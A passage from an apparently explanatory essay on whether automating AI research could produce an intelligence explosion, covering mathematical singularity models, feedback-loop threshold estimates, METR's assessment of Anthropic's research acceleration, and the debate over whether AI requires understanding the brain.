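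How much this matters depends on how capable the company's AI is. If it is as good as the best human researchers at every part of the job, each copy is a researcher of Radford's caliber, and the objection loses most of its force. If it is only as capable as a fast and tireless student, efficiency gains alone might not advance the hardest parts of the research.

### Acceleration without a singularity

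When growth follows the equation with an exponent, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a quirk of that equation. The time A takes to reach infinity is the sum of the times needed for each small step. Under some other equations, the time per step falls fast enough to produce super-exponential growth, but not fast enough for the total to be finite.

One of these equations is dA/dt = A × log(A). Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because having more colleagues to learn from helps a little. A then grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is extremely fast but finite at every date. Kurzweil, who made the technological singularity famous, preferred this equation in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec because it avoids infinity. He didn't expect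 a mathematical singularity, since he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

This exception is narrow by itself, but it matters much more once the model includes the fact that improvement comes in steps. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound jumps each time the signal gets round the loop, although it seems to swell smoothly into a howl. If the two are 30 metres apart, each trip takes about a tenth of a second. The steps in an AI loop can last for months, because someone or something has to design the next system, train it and put it to work. Ord calls the length of one trip round the loop the generation time.

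Suppose each new AI system takes three months to build, and its capability equals its predecessor's plus the square of its predecessor's. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and passes ten trillion after eighteen months. The smooth version of this process, with p = 2, reaches infinity at the end of the first three months. The version with steps never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of systems have been built by any given date and each has added a finite amount.

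Ord turns this into a theorem. Growth in steps reaches a mathematical singularity if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- the generation times, added together for ever, come to a finite total;
- the gains in capability, added together for ever, do not.

The first condition requires infinitely many trips round the loop before some date, so the generation time must shrink quickly towards zero. Trips of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on don't shrink quickly enough, because they add up to Yampolskiy's sum, which has no upper limit. No gain per trip, however large, can make up for this. The second condition is much easier to meet. Adding the same small amount on each trip is enough, and so is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on.

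A rising growth rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a singularity is coming. Suppose capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, capability would still be finite at every future date, though economists using the standard equation might conclude that it was heading to infinity.

### Solomonoff's four years

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had already built a model around a shrinking generation time in 1985. Computing speed was doubling at regular intervals, and Solomonoff asked what would happen if AI did the work that kept it doubling. As Ord retells it, the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run on machines twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and by the end of year four there have been infinitely many. Solomonoff called this moment the infinity point. *Diverse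 Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) calls his paper the first on the subject, and adds that in practice one could expect only a finite, though significant, improvement.

The sum assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each takes 50% more work than the last, the times become 2 years, 1.5, 1.125 and so on, and the infinity point moves from year four to year eight. If each takes twice as much work as the last, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years. Thorstad's figures on falling research productivity in the chip industry show that the amount of work does rise.

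Moravec found in 1999 that progress can run away even if machine speed doesn't double with each generation. If the second generation is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times, the fourth 16 times and so on, the total time for all generations is still finite. If they are only 2, 3 and 4 times as fast, the total is infinite. Moravec thought the assumptions that lead to a singularity were too optimistic, according to *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020).

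A larger problem for both models is that some steps won't keep getting shorter indefinitely. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling can take less than three months, because factories need that long to produce the new chips. Computing speed at year four is then 32 times its starting value rather than infinite, so there is no singularity, but speed still multiplies by 16 every year from then on.

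For people living through it, that would be much like the approach to a singularity. Ord says he hasn't shown self-improving AI to be safe or slow. If the loop made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would arrive every year. But his argument makes the length of the loop at least as important to watch as how much better each new model is. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report that length, especially for the two longest stages of training.

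### What is going to infinity?

Whether growth is super-exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings, for example, show exponential progress as a straight line. But Ord notes that a singularity appears on both the original scale and a logarithmic one, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. Researchers looking for a singularity therefore don't have to decide which of the two is the natural measure.

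Other choices of measure do matter. Suppose an AI system gets 99% of its answers right, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. The average number of answers per mistake rises from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, and it would become infinite if the system were ever perfect. That would be a singularity on this measure, but nothing impossible would have happened, since the share of correct answers would only have risen from 99% to 100%.

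This bears on one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the time horizon devised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is how long a task takes a person. Ord thinks the time horizon behaves rather like the time between mistakes. An infinite time horizon would mean a model never failed at the kinds of computer task in METR's test. Such a model could still be bad at learning from a few examples, or have no original ideas.

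Efficiency, the A in the derivation from Jones, may have the same weakness. With unlimited efficiency, an AI could do any amount of thinking without more computing power. But much of the recent progress comes from training models on problems where a program can check the answer. Ord suspects that where no such check exists, performance might level off however much computing power the system had. A model's efficiency could then reach a singularity while the model remained worse than people at some kinds of work.

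### How an explosion would end

Ord expects an intelligence explosion, if there is one, to go through phases. Progress starts out exponential, at a speed set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of their work, each round of improvement takes less time and the growth rate climbs, making progress super-exponential. Eventually the rounds run at machine speed and can't get any shorter. If each round still improves AI by the same percentage, growth is exponential again, only much faster than before. Then the improvements begin to run out, and the curve flattens.

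He thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but if it improved only those tools, it would soon have nothing left to improve. Redesigning the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. AI might shorten all of these times considerably, but each step would still take some minimum amount of time.

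The level of the plateau is harder to predict. An explosion could stop well short of the limits of intelligence itself, though writers sometimes assume it would reach them. It could stop at the best performance that silicon chips or neural networks allow, or when it ran out of data on skills that nobody has written down. Two explosions that started from different designs could then end at very different levels. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* behaves similarly. The length of the development cycle limits the speed once research is moving fast, and rising difficulty ends the self-amplification.

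### Loops through chips and factories

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed number of chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adds two feedback loops to the one in software. In the first, AI does the research that improves chips. In the second, AI and robots make more chips, and also mine the materials and build the factories.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay |
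|---|---|---|
| Software | algorithms, training methods and data | about three months to train a new leading model |
| Chip technology | the design and quality of chips | many months to produce a stock of the new chips |
| Chip production | the number of chips | years to build new factories |

They expect AI to take over the software loop first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Much of the knowledge behind chip technology passes from master to apprentice in other companies, and new ideas have to be tested in physical experiments. Chip production also needs capable robots.

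Chip production is the slowest loop but probably the strongest. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so its r is about 1 even if the robots' design never improves, and more than 1 if it does. Davidson and colleagues put r at around 1 for software and well above 1 for chip technology. The values add up when several loops run together, because better software and better chips both increase the amount of AI labour. If doubling the research effort gave 0.8 doublings of software and 0.5 of chip quality, neither loop would run away alone, but together they would, with an r of 1.3.

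On this basis the authors put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 50% with the software loop alone, 75% with chip technology added and 90% with all three. These estimates leave out regulation, war and anything else people might do to slow progress, and the authors describe their work as a rough research note. They also point out that all three loops would be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to be of little help with research, so the odds are less independent than they look.

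An explosion that needed chip factories would be less sudden than one in software, because each round of improvement would take longer, but it could go further. Davidson and colleagues measure the room for growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. They estimate that software could increase effective computing power about ten-trillion-fold before reaching physical limits. Better chip technology could multiply that by a million, and greater chip production by a further hundred thousand, or far more if industry captured the sun's energy from space. In recent years, a thousandfold increase has produced an advance about as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-3. By that measure, software alone has room for roughly four more such advances.

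### A singularity within six years

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put the loops into a model of the whole economy. In their model, research in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research, which raises output further. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth in the automated economy becomes explosive when every dollar spent on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

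Two effects that could not make progress run away separately can do so when each feeds the other. Suppose that a 1% improvement in technology eventually leads to 2% more machines, and that 1% more machines eventually lead to a 0.6% improvement in technology. The original 1% improvement then leads to a further improvement of 1.2%, and each round is bigger than the last. If 1% more machines led to only a 0.4% improvement, the further improvement would be 0.8% and the effect would die away. In Kremer's model of population too, as *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* explains, the factors can produce a singularity together when none of them could do so separately.

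Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation in which they set the strength of the feedback loops to match trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI did all software research and automated only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the simulation produced a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent it as long as AI took over further tasks fast enough. This partly answers Thorstad's point that a process can speed up at most tenfold if a tenth of it stays slow, because the slow share can shrink as AI takes over more tasks.

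The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so its six-year figure isn't evidence of when, or whether, that will happen. The singularity is a mathematical one, and nobody should expect to see it on the predicted date. The time each step takes also matters here. If a new leading model takes three months to train, only 24 can be trained in succession in six years, and each new chip factory takes years to build. Unless those times fall a great deal, real progress would depart from the simulated curve well before the six years are up, though there could still be several years of extraordinarily fast growth.

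### Can a million researchers work at once?

The strongest recent criticism of these models concerns the crowding term, λ. Jones's equation allows for researchers getting in each other's way, but each doubling of their number speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there already are. With λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, and would get through a decade of research in less than a day.

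Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He asks readers to imagine a team of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they won't double productivity in ten minutes. They have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over, and some of these steps can't begin until others have finished.

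Some steps in AI research have to happen in sequence. A training run, for example, consists partly of calculations that need the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each experiment finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work and make use of what others find. This is easier for AI, because new copies can start with everything the existing ones have learned, and copies share results without years of training. But they also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

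He therefore adds "parallelization technology", which is whatever allows more researchers to work usefully at the same time, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them. If those means improve at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the standard models are right. If they improve more slowly than that number grows, but still faster than technology in general, there is a slower explosion. If they improve just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

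In Trammell's model, then, data showing that AI algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown aren't enough to predict an explosion, as they are in the standard models. If algorithms have improved more slowly, his model and the standard ones agree that the loop won't explode with a fixed supply of computing power. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. He mainly disputes the evidence that people offer for it, especially forecasts of when it would come.

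Trammell and Ord both start from work that has to happen in sequence, which the smooth equations leave out, and they reach similar conclusions. Ord asks how short one cycle of the feedback loop can get, while Trammell asks how much a growing number of researchers can get done during that cycle. Neither has measured these limits. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time to work on it. Beyond some group size, extra agents would mostly repeat the others' work, and researchers could then test how far better coordination software raised that size.

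## Is the feedback loop strong enough today?

The best available estimate is that the feedback loop isn't strong enough yet, though it is getting stronger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collected the published data on AI research, and its figures imply that the loop has a little over half the strength needed for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers or computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier rate. Both findings can be true, because a loop too weak to sustain acceleration can still double the rate of progress.

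### A threshold of 15%

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. Each of these links has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities together. If the product is above 1, a gain in algorithmic efficiency comes back round the loop as a larger gain, which is the same as saying that the growth exponent p is above 1. Their condition is

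r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

where r is the returns to research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. One point is a small step. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

They estimate r by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. A 2024 study found that the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, which means that efficiency tripled. They assume that research effort also tripled each year, because staff numbers at the leading companies were growing two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. On that assumption, efficiency doubled once for every doubling of effort, so r equals 1.

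They put the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5. Across the models in Epoch AI's data, a roughly 2.7-fold increase in training computing power goes with a 6.5-point rise in capability, or about 4.5 points per doubling. They apply this figure to efficiency by assuming that an algorithm twice as efficient is worth as much as twice the computing power.

They have almost no evidence for the remaining quantity, how strongly research effort responds to capability, so they calculate how large it would have to be for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

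The paper then makes a rough estimate of the real figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies hadn't clearly shown then that AI made engineers any faster. A year later, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

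The choice of unit doesn't affect this result. If a point were half as large, the 6.5 would become 13, and both the threshold and the estimate would fall by about half.

### How far the numbers could move

The value of r depends on old data. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, including 3.5-fold a year from a 2025 study and tenfold a year from an Epoch AI researcher in February 2026. The table shows how these estimates would change the threshold if research effort still tripled every year.

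| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With tenfold growth the threshold drops below 9%, and the conclusion reverses. Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate it as the gain in capability that extra computing power doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues note that outsiders' estimates of the computing power behind models released since 2024 are uncertain. Anyone who overestimates that computing power will underestimate algorithmic progress.

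Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If effort and efficiency both grew tenfold a year, r would again be 1. Estimating r requires both growth rates from the same period, and nobody outside the companies has both for 2026.

The estimate of 9% could easily be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overstated their fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a real gain of that size very unlikely, since AI would have to be as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings and in thinking as well as in coding.

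Even if staff really became four times as productive, research would speed up by less than that, because it also needs computing power. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that research speed is proportional to staff productivity raised to the power 0.55. Under this rule, a fourfold rise in staff productivity would make research about 2.1 times as fast, a gain of 5% per ECI point.

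However, 9% is an average over 16 points, and the later points probably raised research productivity more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised it far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The newest models could therefore be closer to the threshold than the average suggests.

### Why Naam finds a much larger gap

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) says the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, compared with less than twice as strong by Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

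Naam links his diagram of the loop to their paper, so the two sides appear to share a model but disagree about its inputs. The most important input seems to be how much each ECI point raises research productivity. If the other two inputs stay the same and the loop is five to ten times too weak, each point raises productivity by only 1.5% to 3%. Over 16 points, AI would have made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times.

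Values in that range are plausible. Kwa's own estimate, based on the amount of code Anthropic writes, is that AI had made its researchers about 2.5 times as productive by mid-2026. Under Greenblatt's rule, that would make research 1.7 times as fast, just outside the optimistic end of Naam's range. So most of the gap could come from different choices about how far to discount the engineers' survey and whether to count computing power as part of research. Naam also argues that AI's contributions have sharply diminishing returns and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, which would be reasons to choose a lower r.

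Naam also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. That claim was easier to defend in September than after METR's assessment in November. He did acknowledge that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

### Can AI researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Researchers have also estimated returns from the longer history of software. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and by Eth and Davidson (2025) imply that software progress would not accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers. Once AI supplies the research labour, acceleration depends on whether r is above 1. Eth and Davidson thought the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes Erdil and colleagues' evidence as imperfect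 and mixed across kinds of software.

These estimates could also mislead if research depends on experiments as well as ideas. Testing an idea about training usually means training something, which takes chips. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which is how easily a company can substitute one for the other. If it is above 1, enough AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing and designing experiments better. If it is below 1, the supply of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then be possible only if each improvement made the next so much easier that human researchers could have set one off by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

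The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per employee, the two are good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, well above 1.

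But the models were also getting larger, and a small experiment may not show what works in a large model. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the leading models, instead of raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two measures led to opposite conclusions about the same period because the price of computing power fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

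The data can't show which version is right. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as for training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the version with near-frontier experiments, this amounts to assuming that the number of experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the result badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 and final training runs 10%. The error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is no good evidence that it did. The staff figures also include people who aren't researchers, and some of the wages come from job advertisements.

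A related problem affects the 6.5 in the September calibration. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that improvements to the main stage of training had raised efficiency about 2.5-fold a year in the largest models but only 1.5-fold in small ones. Some algorithms may help only when a company also has more chips. If so, an AI that kept improving its algorithms on a fixed set of chips would gain less and less from the improvements.

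The evidence can also be read in a way that is more favorable to a software explosion. Companies have had more chips every year, so researchers have mostly had reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. An AI with a fixed supply of chips might look for different ones. Academic laboratories, which can't afford large training runs, already do this to some extent.

### How much of the research does AI do?

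Anthropic has published more about this than its competitors, and its most striking figures concern code. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* takes that share of code contributions from the company's October securities filing. According to the same article, the filing also put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level.

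Kwa, giving his own view rather than METR's, estimated how much more research gets done when researchers produce eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model puts the increase in their total output at the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. Researchers would move time into coding if it can replace other research work fairly easily, and out of coding if the two need each other, but the estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions.

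The calculation treats a line of code from 2026 as equal to one from before AI agents. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks. The estimate falls to about 2 after correcting for the middle of that range and for AI helping less with the most important code. Engineers may also ask AI for tools they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of every task in a project. Kwa settled on about 2.5 but noted that colleagues disagreed.

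The October figure is much harder to interpret. Kwa points out that the estimate is stable only because 8 happens to be close to *e*². Putting 45 into the same model gives estimates from 3.7 to 12, depending on how easily coding replaces other work. At that level, outsiders can no longer infer much about research from lines of code.

Asking the staff isn't reliable either. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers were allowed to use AI on a random selection of their tasks. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had actually made them about 20% slower. Those models were much weaker, and some of the developers were new to the tools, but the trial showed that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. By then METR couldn't repeat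 the trial, because developers were too reluctant to work without AI. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) considered the company's staff survey to be little evidence of the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

Writing code is also the part of research where AI first succeeded, while many researchers expected it to learn last how to decide which experiments to run. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff and found that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for the models it released in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues report more mixed results from the system cards that AI companies publish with new models. The models generally did better on optimization problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but they solved few of the complex debugging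 problems.

A METR experiment from July 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, gives less support to the idea of a strong feedback loop. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model on which human programmers already compete for the fastest time. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars they made almost no further progress, while people continued to find more. Cunningham and Shetty, two of the researchers, compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit within reach and then struggle to get any higher. The agents' results came from a single run, and newer models have since appeared, but the experiment is still direct evidence against assuming that a company can get any amount of research by paying for more AI.

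### Is progress speeding up?

If AI is doing so much of the work, models should be improving faster. Counting the AI systems a company uses or the code they write can't show whether they are, so METR looked at the results. Between August and October 2026, a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. On well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training computing power didn't explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

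According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the main measure, Anthropic's version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

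Anyone who looks only at released models could miss the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public record also fits a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress before or after. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend, but outsiders can't check those scores.

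Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. METR's public conclusion therefore depends partly on readers trusting its judgement, but it is still better evidence than a company's statement about itself. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

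The number matters because a doubling is one of the warning signs in Anthropic's safety policy. The policy's early-warning threshold is crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's models had crossed this threshold by mid-July. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in that assessment, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluding that Anthropic had already crossed it.

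Other trends show faster progress too, though AI research assistants may not be the reason. The essay *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of the tasks models can complete was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, up from about threefold before 2024. But it predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning, in which models practise on problems with checkable answers, accounts for a sizeable share of computing spending. Moving money into a neglected kind of training can speed up progress for a few years without any feedback loop. METR similarly thought that causes other than AI had probably played a larger part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 than they did a year later.

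All these measures favour tasks with clear answers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and think an acceleration in the narrow ones is more likely in the near term. Even that acceleration could be brief, because of the bottlenecks that Chollet described and because some parts of the training process have little room for improvement. For example, software that already gets half the possible performance out of a chip can only double it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn in their latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the skills relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

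Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, and AI is probably a large part of the reason, but that doesn't mean the loop has passed the threshold. Suppose each point of progress from people and chips adds half a point through the loop. That half point adds a quarter, the quarter adds an eighth, and so on, for a total of two points. If people and chips keep increasing at their usual rate, progress settles at twice its old speed. With Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each point adds about 0.56 of a point, which would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast.

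METR's doubling is therefore close to what a loop of that strength would produce, although a stronger loop that had only just begun to take effect could look the same. The effect increases steeply near the threshold. A loop that returned 0.8 of a point would make progress five times as fast, and one that returned 0.9 would make it ten times as fast, though neither would cause self-sustaining acceleration.

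## Does the human brain have to be understood first?

Companies have built AI that speeds up their own research without knowing how the human brain works. Some scientists have nevertheless argued that machines can't surpass people until neuroscience explains human thought, which would delay any singularity until then. The mathematical results of 2026 refute the general form of that claim, because AI settled problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But machines may still lack some abilities that brains have, and studying brains might be the quickest way to find them.

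People who say that AI needs the brain may mean that it needs a theory of how the brain produces thought. They may instead mean that it needs a copy of a brain, which could work even if nobody understood it. Or they may mean only that it needs as much computing power as a brain has, running any software.

### The complexity brake

The best-known case that the brain must be understood first is *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 article in MIT Technology Review by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves. They were responding to Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity around 2045. They argued that faster computers wouldn't be enough, because somebody would also have to create smarter software. They wrote that such software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", and that science had only begun to develop this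 understanding (reprinted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011).

They expected the understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The more closely neuroscientists look at the brain, the more variation they find. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes the argument that understanding the brain's structure is therefore "getting harder as we learn more".

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out the argument in full, with three possible sources for the software: a detailed understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all of these unlikely by 2045. A brain scan would show the brain's parts but not how they behave, just as a full anatomical diagram of a bird doesn't explain how it flies, a comparison of theirs that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts.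 They thought AI research was far from building an equivalent from scratch and was not improving exponentially.

On this reading, they didn't think a theory of the brain was strictly necessary, although their sentence about prior understanding implies that it is. Their conclusion also depended on a low opinion of AI research, the part of the article that has aged worst. AI Impacts had already objected that they offered too little evidence. Slow progress and a large amount of remaining work don't settle whether the goal will be reached by a particular date.

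### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered within days in the same magazine with *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was paraphrasing. Kurzweil's 2045 date rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that measures such as computing power per dollar improve exponentially over long periods. Allen and Greaves had said that such laws "work until they don't". Kurzweil replied that this is true of a single technology, such as the vacuum tube, but that when one technology nears its limits researchers look harder for the next. He compared research to a gas, whose particles move unpredictably while the gas as a whole behaves predictably. The comparison is loose because a gas contains an enormous number of particles moving more or less independently, whereas research projects are far fewer and share the same funding,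 tools and ideas.

Kurzweil's argument about how much there is to understand was better. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Listing them would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, since each entry must identify one of 86 billion neurons. Kurzweil put the design information in the human genome at only tens of millions of bytes. The genome therefore can't list the connections, so it must hold rules that produce the same patterns repeatedly, and experience has to supply the rest.

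A short recipe can still be very hard to work out. Biologists have the human genome but can't read the design of the brain from it. The argument does describe machine learning rather well, though. The code that defines and trains a language model is also short, and training fills in the billions of parameters.

Kurzweil agreed with Allen and Greaves more than the exchange suggests. He wanted researchers to study how types of neuron work and how the brain's modules connect, and then to use the same methods in AI, rather than simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He also mentioned briefly that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions," which has turned out to be the most important point in the exchange.

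### Who still makes the claim?

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the brain research company Numenta, has defended something close to the strict version. MIT Technology Review headlined a 2021 interview with him "We'll never have true AI without first understanding the brain". Hawkins thinks that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of thousands of similar columns that each learn models of objects, and that AI should work the same way.

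Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) argue more mildly in *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* that "to accelerate progress in AI, we must invest in fundamental research in NeuroAI", a field that combines neuroscience with AI. The co-authors include Hawkins, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who helped invent deep learning. Saying that neuroscience would speed up AI implies that AI can advance without it, so the paper does not make neuroscience a precondition.

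### How to copy a brain

The writer Lincoln Cannon answers Allen differently, arguing in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Whole brain emulation would do this for a particular brain by copying its structure into software that behaves as the brain does.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match the brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them by the same internal causes. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer would find the memory or report that it wasn't there.

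Making an emulation takes four steps:

1. **Record the living brain.** Researchers measure when neurons fire, using electrodes or proteins that glow when a neuron is active. They also switch some neurons on or off to see how others respond.
2. **Map the wiring.** They preserve the dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph these with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The finished wiring map is a connectome.
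3. **Build the model.** Equations describe how each neuron responds to its inputs. Researchers adjust the numbers in the equations until the model's activity matches the recordings.
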